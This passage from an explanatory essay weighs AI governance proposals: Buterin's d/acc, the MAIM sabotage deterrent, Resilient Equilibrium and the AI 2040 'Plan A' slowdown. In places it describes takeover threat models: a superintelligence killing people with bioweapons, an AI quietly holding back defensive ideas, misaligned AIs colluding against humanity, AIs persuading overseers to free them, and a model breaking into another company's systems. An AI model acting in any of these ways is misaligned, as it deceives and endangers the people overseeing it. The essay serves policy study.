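Buterin's milder proposal is to make people pay for the harm their AI causes. He would start with users, because they decide what to do with it. A business that has to pay for its AI's mistakes has a reason to prefer a tool that responds to its staff over an agent that acts alone. Many users couldn't pay for a disaster, so he would also make the companies that develop AI or sell access to it liable. Owners of equipment that an AI hijacks to do catastrophic harm would be liable too, which would give a laboratory a strong reason to secure any machines that an AI could use to make a virus.

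Liability encourages people to buy defences without an official choosing which ones they need. But no one could sue after human extinction, and liability doesn't deter anyone who expects to escape the courts. Buterin concedes that this includes armies, which he thinks are the most likely source of a disastrous superintelligence.

If liability isn't enough, Buterin would add a way to limit computing power. Each industrial AI chip would contain a component that shuts it down unless it receives three signatures every week from major international bodies, at least one of which has no military ties. The signatures would work for every chip or for none, so nobody could stop a rival's chips and leave an ally's running. In an emergency, the signatories could cut the world's computing power by 90 to 99 percent for a year or two.

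He prefers to regulate hardware because rules that fit today's AI quickly go out of date. For example, SB-1047, a California bill, covered models that cost more than $100 million to train. The Chinese company DeepSeek then trained a leading model for about $6 million.

The brake is somewhat at odds with the rest of d/acc because it gives institutions a lot of power: any one signatory could stop most of the world's AI by refusing to sign. The all-or-nothing rule prevents signatories from playing favourites, but they could still use the threat of refusal as blackmail. Buterin regards both the brake and liability as stopgaps, since a laptop will probably be able to do in five years what takes a supercomputer now. They are useful only if people spend the time gained building defences.

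### Why power no longer spreads by itself

In December 2025, Buterin published *Balance of Power*, an essay about why governments, companies and mass movements have become harder to restrain. People need all three but also have reason to fear them. Two things used to limit their power. Large organisations were hard to run, because orders got lost on the way down and staff pursued their own interests. Knowledge also leaked out, as workers changed jobs and competitors took products apart to copy them.

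Buterin thinks economies of scale now outweigh these limits. An organisation with twice its rival's resources can often make more than twice the progress, and automation lets a few people run operations that once needed thousands. Knowledge also spreads less easily to competitors. They could buy a steam engine and see how it worked, but using an AI model over the internet doesn't give them the model itself.

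He proposes ways to make knowledge and control spread again. One is compulsory diffusion, where governments make companies share technology or adopt common standards. The European Union, for example, requires phones to have the same charging port, and China has long pressed foreign manufacturers to share their methods with local partners. Another is adversarial interoperability, which means connecting to a platform without its owner's permission. For example, an app could show posts from a social network in whatever order the reader prefers, so that readers escape the company's control over what they see without losing touch with their friends.

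Buterin also recommends open source, in which inventors publish their designs for anyone to use and change. In *权力集中与技术滥用* (2025), the Chinese translation of an essay on this subject, he quotes a prediction that an unregulated market in anti-ageing treatments would create a permanent global underclass. If the design of a treatment is public, poor countries can make it themselves.

These remedies work better for phones, medicines and social networks than for the most advanced AI. An app that connects to a company's AI model still relies on that company's computers, and it gives no access to a stronger model that the company keeps for its own research. Compulsory diffusion could reach that model, but only if a government were strong enough to force the company to share it, and such a government would be well placed to keep the technology for itself.

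### The dispute over *AI 2027*

A superintelligence trying to kill people would be the hardest test for d/acc. Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and others described one in their April 2025 scenario, *AI 2027*. In its worse ending, the United States is racing China, and the fictional American company OpenBrain wrongly believes it has aligned its AI. A system called Consensus-1 ends up controlling the world. In mid-2030, it releases a dozen biological weapons that spread unnoticed, triggers them with a chemical spray and sends drones after the survivors.

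Buterin thinks this would take longer than *AI 2027* suggests, but accepts the scenario's pace for the sake of argument. He objects that only one side in the scenario benefits from the new technology. Medicine has cured cancer and ageing by 2029, yet a year later people are as vulnerable to disease as ever. He argues that if the strongest AI can cover fields and forests with factories by 2030, the second-strongest can put filters and sensors in people's buildings.

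The defences wouldn't have to be perfect. An AI that already holds a powerful position has a lot to lose, so a high chance that its attack would at least partly fail might deter it. Buterin thinks this would work only if Consensus-1 doesn't control every local security force, can't disable everyone's defences by hacking them, and doesn't control information so completely that nobody wants to defend themselves.

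Kokotajlo agrees with much of this. He values defensive technology, thinks hostility to open source becomes riskier if Buterin is right, and doesn't want the world to rely on a single dominant AI. But he insists that the most powerful AIs at any given time must be aligned, even if some weaker ones are not. In his scenario, nobody learns how to make an AI loyal to anyone until it is too late. By then, the leading companies have absorbed or crushed their rivals, and their misaligned AIs design whatever defences people get. He also thinks defences alone wouldn't win a war. Even if France's power grid could resist every hacker, France would still face an army of robots built in American and Chinese factories.

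The dispute is over whether trustworthy AIs would exist close to the frontier. In *AI #125* (2025), an issue of his weekly newsletter, Zvi Mowshowitz says this question is common to many of the disagreements. Buterin imagines that the leading AI is hostile but slightly weaker ones still serve people. Mowshowitz accepts that this would change a great deal, but asks why ordinary people would have loyal AIs if the leading company doesn't.

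Without a trustworthy AI, people would have to notice for themselves if an untrustworthy one was sabotaging their defences. Tom Davidson, a co-author of *AI-enabled coups*, suggests that a company could ask its AI for the 50 most promising defensive projects and ask human experts for their own list. If the AI missed an excellent idea, the company would have some evidence of misalignment and could train it to stop holding back. Kokotajlo doubts that the evidence would persuade enough people. An AI could present many useful projects and neglect only those that would stop a takeover, and its makers might never agree on whether this showed bad intent. He concedes that the check would be more useful if the whole company distrusted its AI and cared about defence, but in his scenario the company's leaders trust it.

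Davidson and Kokotajlo also disagree about how far behind the frontier a trustworthy AI could be and still help. Davidson thinks it could be six months behind, because a takeover and building physical defences would both take years. Kokotajlo thinks six months is probably too much. He would be more hopeful if several American companies stayed within three months of the frontier and at least one had an aligned AI. But he expects aligning an AI to set a company back by more than three months. If he is right about both, a company that does this work will be too far behind to help.

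Several misaligned AIs might also join forces. Lukas Finnveden, who co-wrote *AGI and Lock-in*, expects that they would overthrow humanity together and share what they gained. Davidson asks why none of them would betray the others to people, who could offer a reward that courts would enforce. Another commenter suggests that an AI might prefer 80 percent of the reachable universe from a deal with humanity to a third of it from a deal with two other AIs. Finnveden doubts that people would credibly offer so much, and he thinks people would eventually be unable to tell which AI was telling the truth. Davidson's plan seems most promising for AIs that want only modest resources, because people could give them what they want and would lose little by keeping their word.

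A simple calculation shows what is at stake in these disagreements. Suppose three developers are equally advanced, and each has a 70 percent chance of aligning its AI. If defence is so strong that one aligned AI can protect everyone, a catastrophe happens only if all three developers fail:

0.3³ = 0.027, or 2.7 percent.

If attack is so easy that one misaligned AI can destroy everyone, all three developers must succeed. The chance of catastrophe is then

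1 − 0.7³ = 0.657, or 65.7 percent.

With a single dominant developer, the risk would be 30 percent. Spreading power is therefore much safer than concentrating it if defence wins, and much more dangerous if attack wins. But this assumes that developers succeed or fail independently. Abram Demski, who also commented on Buterin's essay, points out that even hundreds of companies would train their AIs with similar methods and data. If they all succeed or fail together, the risk is 30 percent however many there are.

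Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest writers to warn about superintelligence, doubts that defences arrive in time even when they are possible. He asks why nobody built an AI that can talk people out of AI-induced psychosis before the problem appeared. He adds that even COVID-19 didn't lead governments to invest heavily in preventing the next disaster. Buterin cites cleaner city air and the recovery of the ozone layer as evidence that people can fix what technology breaks, but those repairs also began after the damage was done, which is too late for a danger that leaves no survivors.

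### If the AI is loyal

An aligned superintelligence could also end the balance of power on which liberal democracy rests. Courts, voters and the press can restrain a government that needs people to carry out its orders, but they could not restrain a superintelligence far stronger than everyone else combined. It might respect elections and protect minorities, but only because it, or the person it obeyed, wanted to. Buterin sees this problem in the better ending of *AI 2027*, where the United States slows down to make its AI safer. He doesn't see how humanity would ever stop depending on the goodwill of a single mind.

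With many loyal AIs, at least no single one could dictate to the rest. But Mowshowitz argues that people in Buterin's scenario would still end up without real power, because AIs would tell them what to think and make every important decision. To protect people from a superhuman persuader, an adviser would have to judge things they couldn't judge themselves, so they would have to trust it almost completely.

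Buterin takes this danger seriously in *My techno-optimism*. He finds the future of *Star Trek*, where people command starships and computers obey them, incredibly unstable, because ships that didn't have to wait for human orders would outperform those that did. The computers might also talk their way out of obeying, much as someone enslaved by an eight-year-old could probably persuade the child, after enough conversation, to sign a paper setting them free. Even in Iain M. Banks's *Culture* novels, where superintelligent machines treat people kindly, Buterin thinks the people are little more than pets.

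His own solution is to keep people involved in the thinking. Developers would build tools instead of highly autonomous agents, then use technologies such as brain implants to connect people and AI more and more closely until the superintelligence combined both. His objection to *Star Trek* seems to apply here too. If human commanders slow a starship down, the human part of a combined mind could also slow it down, and competitors would be tempted to leave the human part out. d/acc can protect people from anyone who tries to take their power by force, but it does much less to keep them useful.

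### Biology, where attack is cheap

Open access gives the same tools to people who want to defend others and people who want to harm them. Developers can train a model to refuse dangerous requests, but if they publish the model itself, users can remove those refusals, and the developers can't take the model back. In July 2025, OpenAI delayed its first open model in years to run extra safety tests. Mowshowitz reports that its chief executive, Sam Altman, gave the fact that a release can't be undone as a reason.

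How much this matters depends on how quickly defenders can respond. A software company that finds a flaw can send a fix to a billion computers within days. A new vaccine takes longer because people have to test it, manufacture it and persuade others to take it, and filters have to be installed building by building. Attackers can move much faster: Buterin noted in *My techno-optimism* that someone could already design a genetic sequence, order it from a laboratory and receive it within five days. He also warned that a person could release a virus without anyone finding out who made it, so the threat of punishment might not deter them.

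The number of people with access also matters. Suppose an AI model enables any user to make a pandemic virus, and each year one user in 10 million tries. With 10 million users, the chance of at least one attempt in a year is about 63 percent. With 10,000 carefully chosen users, it is at most about 0.1 percent. These numbers are illustrative, but they show why an open model can be dangerous even if almost everyone uses it well.

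Buterin wants to protect potential victims ("armor the sheep") instead of hunting down attackers. Kokotajlo replies that hunting down attackers is sometimes the only option. He points out that society catches murderers because it can't put everyone in body armour, and says biology may be similar until clean air and rapid tests are almost universal. Mowshowitz is highly sceptical that defence will have the advantage in biology, and adds that a superintelligence could choose whichever form of attack people had neglected. Buterin admits that his biological defences don't cover mosquito-sized killer drones or mirror life (organisms built from mirror-image molecules that the immune system might not recognise). But he thinks these would be less likely to kill everyone at once, and that it is easier to see how to defend against them.

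Open access can be selective. Laboratories can publish vaccine recipes, designs for air sensors and tools for securing software while withholding models that are good at designing viruses. Buterin mainly wants to stop any one actor from getting so far ahead that nobody else can defend themselves, and he doesn't think speeding up frontier AI is good just because it happens in the open. A dangerous model also does less harm if it becomes public after most buildings have air filters than before.

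### Which dangers it would lower or raise

d/acc would probably do most to lower the chance that one company, leader or government takes permanent control, since everyone else would be harder to conquer, deceive or watch. It would also reduce the damage from natural pandemics and ordinary cyberattacks. It should help against a single misaligned AI if trustworthy AIs of similar strength exist, but not much if all the strongest AIs share the same flaw.

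Spreading power through defensive technology and open access could raise the chance of an engineered pandemic if dangerous tools spread faster than the defences. It might also make existing dictatorships last longer, because defences against invasion would make it harder for other countries to liberate their citizens. Those citizens would need their own defences against the regime, which a dictator would try to keep from them. Gradual disempowerment could also get worse, because competition between many powers gives each a reason to replace its people with AI.

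Spreading power could raise or lower the risk of AI takeover. More developers at the frontier means more chances for one of them to make a fatal mistake, but better defences make each mistake less likely to be fatal. If the extra developers raised the chance of takeover from 8 to 12 percent, for example, defences would have to remove a third of that 12 percent risk to bring it back to 8.

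## Keeping the balance between states by deterrence or agreed slowdown

Defensive technology takes years to spread, and a rival country might build superintelligence first. A government that fears this can threaten to wreck the rival's AI projects, or it can offer to slow down if the rival does the same. Both approaches require each side to know a great deal about what the other is building.

### Deterrence by sabotage

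Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, is a standoff in which any state that tries to dominate the others through AI can expect them to sabotage its project. Hendrycks and colleagues proposed it in March 2025. They compare it to mutual assured destruction, the nuclear standoff in which neither superpower dared attack because the other would destroy it in return.

The argument starts from the position of a country that sees a rival approaching superintelligence. If the rival loses control of its AI, everyone is in danger. If the rival keeps control, it could invent weapons that overturn the nuclear balance, for example by finding every hidden missile submarine, and then dictate to everyone else. Waiting is dangerous either way, so the country has the usual motive for a preventive war, though it may only have to disable some data centres.

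Hendrycks and colleagues list the possible attacks in order of escalation. First, spies find out what a developer is training. Next, hackers or blackmailed employees secretly tamper with the training data or the model so that the model turns out worse than expected, much as the Stuxnet computer worm damaged Iran's nuclear enrichment programme. If secret methods fail, the attacker can openly disable a data centre's cooling or power supply, then fire missiles at it, and finally threaten targets unrelated to AI. Hendrycks and colleagues think missiles would probably be unnecessary.

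"Superintelligence Strategy" estimates that burying a state's data centres would make construction take three to five times as long and push the total cost into the hundreds of billions of dollars. Rivals could also sabotage the site during construction. The paper concludes that MAIM already describes relations between the AI superpowers, and that it will restrain governments once they recognise this.

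MAIM could also lower the risk that governments accept. In a race, officials might tolerate a double-digit chance of losing control of AI because they think losing to a rival would be worse. Before the first atomic bomb test, the physicist Arthur Compton set the highest acceptable chance of igniting the atmosphere at three in a million. A 10 percent risk is about 33,000 times as large. Under MAIM, any rival that finds the risk unacceptable can disable the AI project creating it, so the great power least willing to accept risk sets the limit for all of them.

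### Where the threat could fail

The threat deters only if rivals can detect a bid for dominance, recognise when it has gone too far and stop it without starting a wider war. Michael Mazarr of the research organisation RAND doubts that they can do any of this reliably. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, he argues that intelligence about a rival's progress would rarely be good enough to justify starting a war.

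Some illustrative numbers show why. Suppose a rival makes a bid for dominance in 2 percent of years. Spies notice 90 percent of these bids but also raise a false alarm in 10 percent of the other years. The chance that an alarm is correct is then

(0.02 × 0.9) / (0.02 × 0.9 + 0.98 × 0.1) = 0.155, or 15.5 percent.

A government that attacked after every alarm would hit a harmless project about five times out of six. If inspections cut false alarms to 1 percent of quiet years, about 65 percent of alarms would be correct. Hendrycks and colleagues want states to use the threat of sabotage to demand such inspections. They suggest that AI inspectors could examine a rival's code and report only whether it breaks the rules, without revealing secrets.

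Governments would also have to agree on what counts as going too far. An obvious candidate is what Hendrycks and colleagues call an intelligence recursion, in which AIs do AI research entirely by themselves. Even a tenfold speedup would fit a decade of AI development into a year. But AI already does much of the work in AI research, and full automation may arrive gradually. In a passage that Lifland quotes, Dario Amodei describes a broad spectrum, from AI writing routine code to models building their own successors without any human understanding. A country could move along this spectrum in steps that each seem too small to justify an attack.

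Mazarr also doubts that the attacks would work. He thinks neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. Cyberattacks are easier, but they might only delay a project. How often sabotage has to succeed depends on how bad a failed bid would be for the government making it. If failure does so little harm that an 11 percent chance of success makes a bid worthwhile, rivals have to stop almost nine bids in ten. If failure would mean nuclear war and a government would want at least a 60 percent chance of success, stopping about four in ten is enough to deter it. Nuclear threats can deter even when nobody is sure they would be carried out, because the punishment is so terrible. Losing a data centre is much less terrible, and a harsher punishment would bring the two sides closer to war.

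The threat of attack may also be least effective against the fastest attempts to build superintelligence. Mazarr points out that a country that succeeded before its rivals attacked could use the superintelligence to block them.

To limit escalation, Hendrycks and colleagues propose that governments explain the ladder to one another in advance, so that nobody mistakes a cyberattack for the start of a war, and that they build large data centres far from cities. They recommend covert cyberattacks partly because training runs often go wrong anyway, which helps to hide the attacker. But this also makes accidents hard to tell from attacks, so a government whose training run failed by accident might blame a rival and retaliate. A hotline between governments could help, and Amodei notes that the White House has taken steps to set one up with China for reporting AI incidents.

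Mazarr thinks MAIM gets nuclear deterrence backwards. In the Cold War, each side could retaliate after any first strike, so neither could gain by striking first. Under MAIM, governments would strike first, on ambiguous evidence. He fears this would create a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror". Hendrycks and colleagues could reply that the nuclear balance also had to be maintained deliberately, for example by the 1972 treaty that limited missile defences and so kept both superpowers vulnerable. They want a similar understanding that nobody will fortify data centres. They don't expect the standoff to last for decades, since countries that want the benefits of better AI would have a reason to accept inspections.

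### A plan for a gradual and uneven transition

MAIM is designed for a sudden leap by one country, but Mazarr expects superintelligence to emerge from many small steps and to arrive in some fields long before others. An AI might be superhuman at writing software while new drugs still needed years of trials and new weapons still needed factories. If he is right, there would be no single moment when one country became able to impose its will on all the others, or when attacking it became justified.

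The dangers he expects are smaller and more frequent, such as a terrorist who designs a pathogen with AI or a model that does serious damage by itself. Bombing another country's data centres would do little about these. His alternative, which he calls Resilient Equilibrium, starts with the United States and China formally promising not to attack each other's AI projects. Because neither would fully trust the other's promise, both would also monitor each other closely and keep investing in AI to avoid falling decisively behind.

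Mazarr's proposal centres on resilience. Countries would protect power grids and hospitals, prepare to operate during disruption, and hide, disperse and harden their AI infrastructure so that no surprise attack could disable it and nobody would be tempted to try. Hendrycks and colleagues recommend nearly the opposite for data centres, which they want to stay vulnerable so that nobody dares to race.

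Mazarr's approach seems safer if power shifts smoothly. If it doesn't, a country that has hardened its data centres could use that protection to try to dominate others. Mazarr admits that leaders might become more aggressive if they expected a sudden, decisive threshold. METR's finding that Anthropic's progress has roughly doubled in speed is a reason to be less confident than he is in a drawn-out transition, though it doesn't show that such a threshold is coming.

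Resilient Equilibrium also does little to slow AI down. Each country has to stay close to the frontier, so a misaligned superintelligence could still arrive as soon as it would have otherwise. Someone who attributes the 10 percent risk mostly to AI takeover would need additional safeguards.

### Plan A: an agreed delay until about 2040

The most detailed proposal for an agreed slowdown is the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, a scenario published in July 2026. In it, the United States and China act together to delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. The group calls this Plan A because it is a recommendation rather than a prediction. Planned Obsolescence's *total research transparency would be nice* describes the plan, at its most basic, as an arms control deal that lets both countries take their time without worrying that the other will cut corners.

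Scott Alexander, who wrote some of the plan's text, explains it in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*. Neither government trusts the other, so the deal has to work even if both try to cheat. The governments would begin with the supply of new AI chips, which only a few companies can design and a few factories can make. Inspectors at those factories would check that chips go only to licensed customers.

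The two governments would then look for existing chips. Most are in data centres that use as much electricity as a power plant produces, and sales records would help trace the rest. The AI Futures Project estimates that the governments could find 98.5 percent of the chips. They would move these chips to licensed sites, where each country's auditors could install monitoring equipment and check that the other wasn't secretly training dangerous models. This equipment would take another year or two to develop.

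Companies would keep building AI at the monitored sites, under a limit on capability that both countries raised at the same rate. They would pause in the mid-2030s, when AIs matched the best human experts. Guards would search everyone entering or leaving the data centres, and the internet connections would be so slow that copying a model out would take decades. AIs from other companies and countries would watch for suspicious behaviour. Billions of expert-level AIs would work on alignment, and if they hadn't solved it by 2040, the pause could continue.

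### How Plan A would spread power and stay reversible

Plan A would make companies publish how they train their models, but would treat customers' conversations separately. Publication would let safety researchers spot dangerous methods and let competitors catch up, so that several companies in several countries reached the same level. Each country would regulate its own companies, with no single world regulator. Countries outside the original deal would get data centres on their territory, access to the AIs and a share of the wealth in return for following the rules.

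Plan A also has to allow for the deal collapsing. If the world's stock of AI chips doubled every year for five years, a resumed race would start with 32 times as many chips and could go much faster than the one the deal had stopped. The plan would therefore make chips added after the agreement easy to destroy. Each country might hold a switch that disables the other's new chips. They could also put new data centres within each other's reach, such as American ones in Mongolia and Chinese ones in Canada. This would make the threat behind MAIM part of a treaty, and countries should be able to carry out that threat without killing anyone.

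Even with this slowdown, the economy would change faster than ever before. In the scenario, it grows by about 85 percent a year in the early 2030s, and only 8 percent of Americans still have paid work by 2036 or 2037. A "citizen's dividend" replaces lost wages, rising from $25,000 per person in 2033 to $1.6 million in 2035, after adjusting for falling prices.

Such growth could itself upset the balance of power. If the American economy grew by 150 percent a year and China's by 100 percent, their relative size would change over ten years by a factor of

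(2.5 / 2)¹⁰ = 9.3.

To avoid this, governments would limit AI-driven growth and confine it to special zones that all parties could monitor. But ordinary people could still gradually lose much of their power, and the dividend would last only as long as politicians kept paying it.

Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the plan, puts the chance of total catastrophe at about 15 percent even if governments adopt it. He supports the plan because he thinks every alternative is worse.

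### Secret projects and lost benefits

The 1.5 percent of chips that inspectors couldn't find might be enough for a secret military project, but the AI Futures Project calculates that such a project would need more than a decade to produce a decisive advantage. Publishing research openly makes that delay harder to guarantee, because the secret project could copy every algorithm others published while sharing nothing. The scenario's governments therefore try to make progress depend mostly on using more chips, which a hidden project would lack.

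Better algorithms and chips would also make dangerous AI cheaper to train. Once a university's computers could train it, inspectors could no longer rely on finding huge data centres. Alexander therefore thinks the countries would have a few decades at most to get what they wanted from the deal. The deal might end sooner for political reasons. The START treaties limited American and Russian nuclear weapons for decades, but Russia suspended the last of them in 2023 and it expired in 2026. The nuclear agreement with Iran barely lasted two years. If Plan A had a 5 percent chance of collapsing each year, it would have a 57 percent chance of lasting eleven years.

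People who want faster AI object that slowing down would postpone medical cures and economic growth. Semafor quotes Kokotajlo's reply: "We're not exactly de-growthers." Alexander argues that even the slower path could bring a cure for cancer by 2035 and growth far beyond what most supporters of faster AI expect. That is a good reply to people who expect only modest progress, but it is less convincing to someone who thinks an aligned superintelligence could arrive in 2030, since many people would die during the additional ten years.

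### Who would control the controls

*AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* warns that the monitoring would give governments physical access to almost everything people do with AI. Plan A guarantees that companies won't store some customers' conversations, but the full guarantee covers computing capacity equal to only 100,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips. The limit for capacity without any such guarantee is a million times higher, equal to 100 billion H100s. The plan also bans new advanced open models, so people couldn't escape the monitoring by running a powerful AI themselves.

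One of Plan A's authors replied that the plan would still work with much more private use and without the ban on open models. The critic mainly worries that nothing would force governments to keep the privacy rules, while elaborate measures would stop them from leaving the rest of the deal. Another commenter adds that officials with the power to carry out Plan A could choose a version that gave them more control. A commenter on the AI Futures Project's announcement asks why the US government wouldn't simply take over the AI companies.

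The two countries would also need a way to settle disputes. In the scenario, a Chinese company finds in 2031 that it might be able to build AIs that keep learning while they work. Chinese regulators think this is safe, but American regulators want to ban it. The two presidents bargain, threaten and shout at each other until they agree to a ban. The critic objects that an agreement should provide a better procedure than this, especially if each country can cripple the other's economy. The author replies that the group would welcome one, but that even an open argument between governments would improve on the present situation.

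A country might also use the switches for reasons unrelated to AI safety. If China's economy depended less on AI chips than America's, China might gain by destroying both countries' chips. An unstable leader might do so for no good reason. Nuclear powers can detect missiles in flight, but evidence that an AI project had become dangerous would probably come from experts who disagreed with one another.

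### How likely an agreement is

Plan A assumes that China would want a deal because it is behind. The critic is less sure, because although the United States leads by perhaps eight months in AI models, China leads in batteries, electricity, industrial robots and many other technologies, and its government might not believe that an eight-month lead would be decisive. The plan's author concedes that China would have less reason to agree if it caught up, but points out that the United States would then have more reason to.

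Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, thinks the terms of a deal are the obstacle. Plan A would offer China access to research and time to catch up, which are what Washington would be least willing to give away. A deal that preserved a large American lead would look to Beijing like a way to hold China down. Good inspections can show whether countries are keeping an agreement, but the countries would still have to agree on how much each should gain from it.

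In *My AI Opinions*, Alexander gives a 15 percent chance that negotiations would lead to a well-designed pause if the United States decided today to seek one with China. By well-designed, he means one that would satisfy both countries and most of the AI safety community. Chinese leaders have expressed concern about AI, and a delay would help the country that is behind. But American experts say China is very difficult to negotiate with, and he expects the current US administration to handle the talks badly.

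He gives a 40 percent chance that the two countries will agree to such a pause before the point of no return. This estimate is higher because it leaves many years for an AI disaster to frighten governments or for a more sympathetic administration to take office. It doesn't assume that the United States already wants a pause. He still thinks a good agreement will probably not come in time, and he worries that a bad one could be worse than none, for example by holding back only the countries that obey it. Kokotajlo and his co-authors put the chance of Plan A or something like it at 5 to 20 percent.

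The AI Futures Project has since become more open to starting with domestic regulation, which its *How to pace the US frontier* suggests may be good. Kokotajlo now thinks the United States should regulate its own companies and then invite China to match it. He expects this to slow China somewhat even without a deal, because Chinese developers learn so much from American ones. If negotiations failed and China seemed determined to race, Lifland would resume development as slowly as possible without losing the lead, while trying to slow China down.

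### One company's restraint

A company that slows down alone faces a similar problem on a smaller scale, because it can't be sure its competitors will follow. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that OpenAI paused its training after one of its models broke into the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said afterwards that developers might have to slow down to give society time to adapt. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Fortune (2026) that temporary slowdowns were a good first step, but the leading companies needed "predictable, verifiable pacing".

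Anthropic's delay of at least six weeks is also voluntary. Amodei said that no particular incident prompted the delay and that the company wanted to hold itself to a higher standard (Ortutay, 2026, *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*). Anthropic would use the time to improve security and alignment.

The AI Futures Project estimates, using its model, that Anthropic's six-week delay will postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only 2 to 3 days, or about 5 to 7 percent of the six weeks, although Amodei calls the delay very substantial. Lifland, who reports the estimate, thinks it is slightly too low. The effect is small because Anthropic is delaying one stage of training while the rest of its research continues. If the estimate is right, Anthropic will also lose much less than six weeks of its lead.

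A delay to pretraining is also hard for outsiders to judge. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post about the announcement asks whether Anthropic had finished pretraining some models and would have moved on to later stages anyway. Another replies that an employee would probably expose a fake pause. Roger Dearnaley points out that Anthropic is also moving many researchers from improving capabilities to safety work, which could matter more than the six-week delay.

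Lifland expects more from waiting periods, during which a company may not use a new model to help improve the next one. Anthropic is trying a period of 14 days. If it did this for every new model, the AI Futures Project estimates it would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four. Amodei suggests the law should require 60 to 90 days at first. The group estimates this would delay the first milestone by about two months and the second by three and a half to five months, assuming the rule applied to every improvement from January 2027 onward. Even these longer delays are very short compared with the ten years that Plan A is meant to gain.

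### What each proposal holds steady

| Proposal | What it tries to hold steady | What it lets change |
|---|---|---|
| MAIM | The balance of power between the strongest states | AI capability, up to the point where a rival would attack |
| Resilient Equilibrium | Each state's ability to withstand an attack and retaliate | AI capability, as fast as competition drives it |
| Plan A | The balance between the United States and China, and a shared limit on AI capability | The economy, most people's work and, gradually, the limit itself |
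| Anthropic's delay | The start of one company's next pretraining run | Its other research and everything its competitors do |

MAIM and Resilient Equilibrium protect states from one another but not citizens from their own governments. Plan A tries to protect citizens too, by making AI research public and by letting many companies reach the frontier.

Plan A also aims to eventually end the balance between human governments. Once everyone is confident that the AIs are aligned, perhaps around 2040, governments would give them the final say over nuclear weapons and other means of seizing power. Presidents and parliaments would still make everyday policy, but an AI could refuse an order to launch nuclear missiles or carry out a coup.
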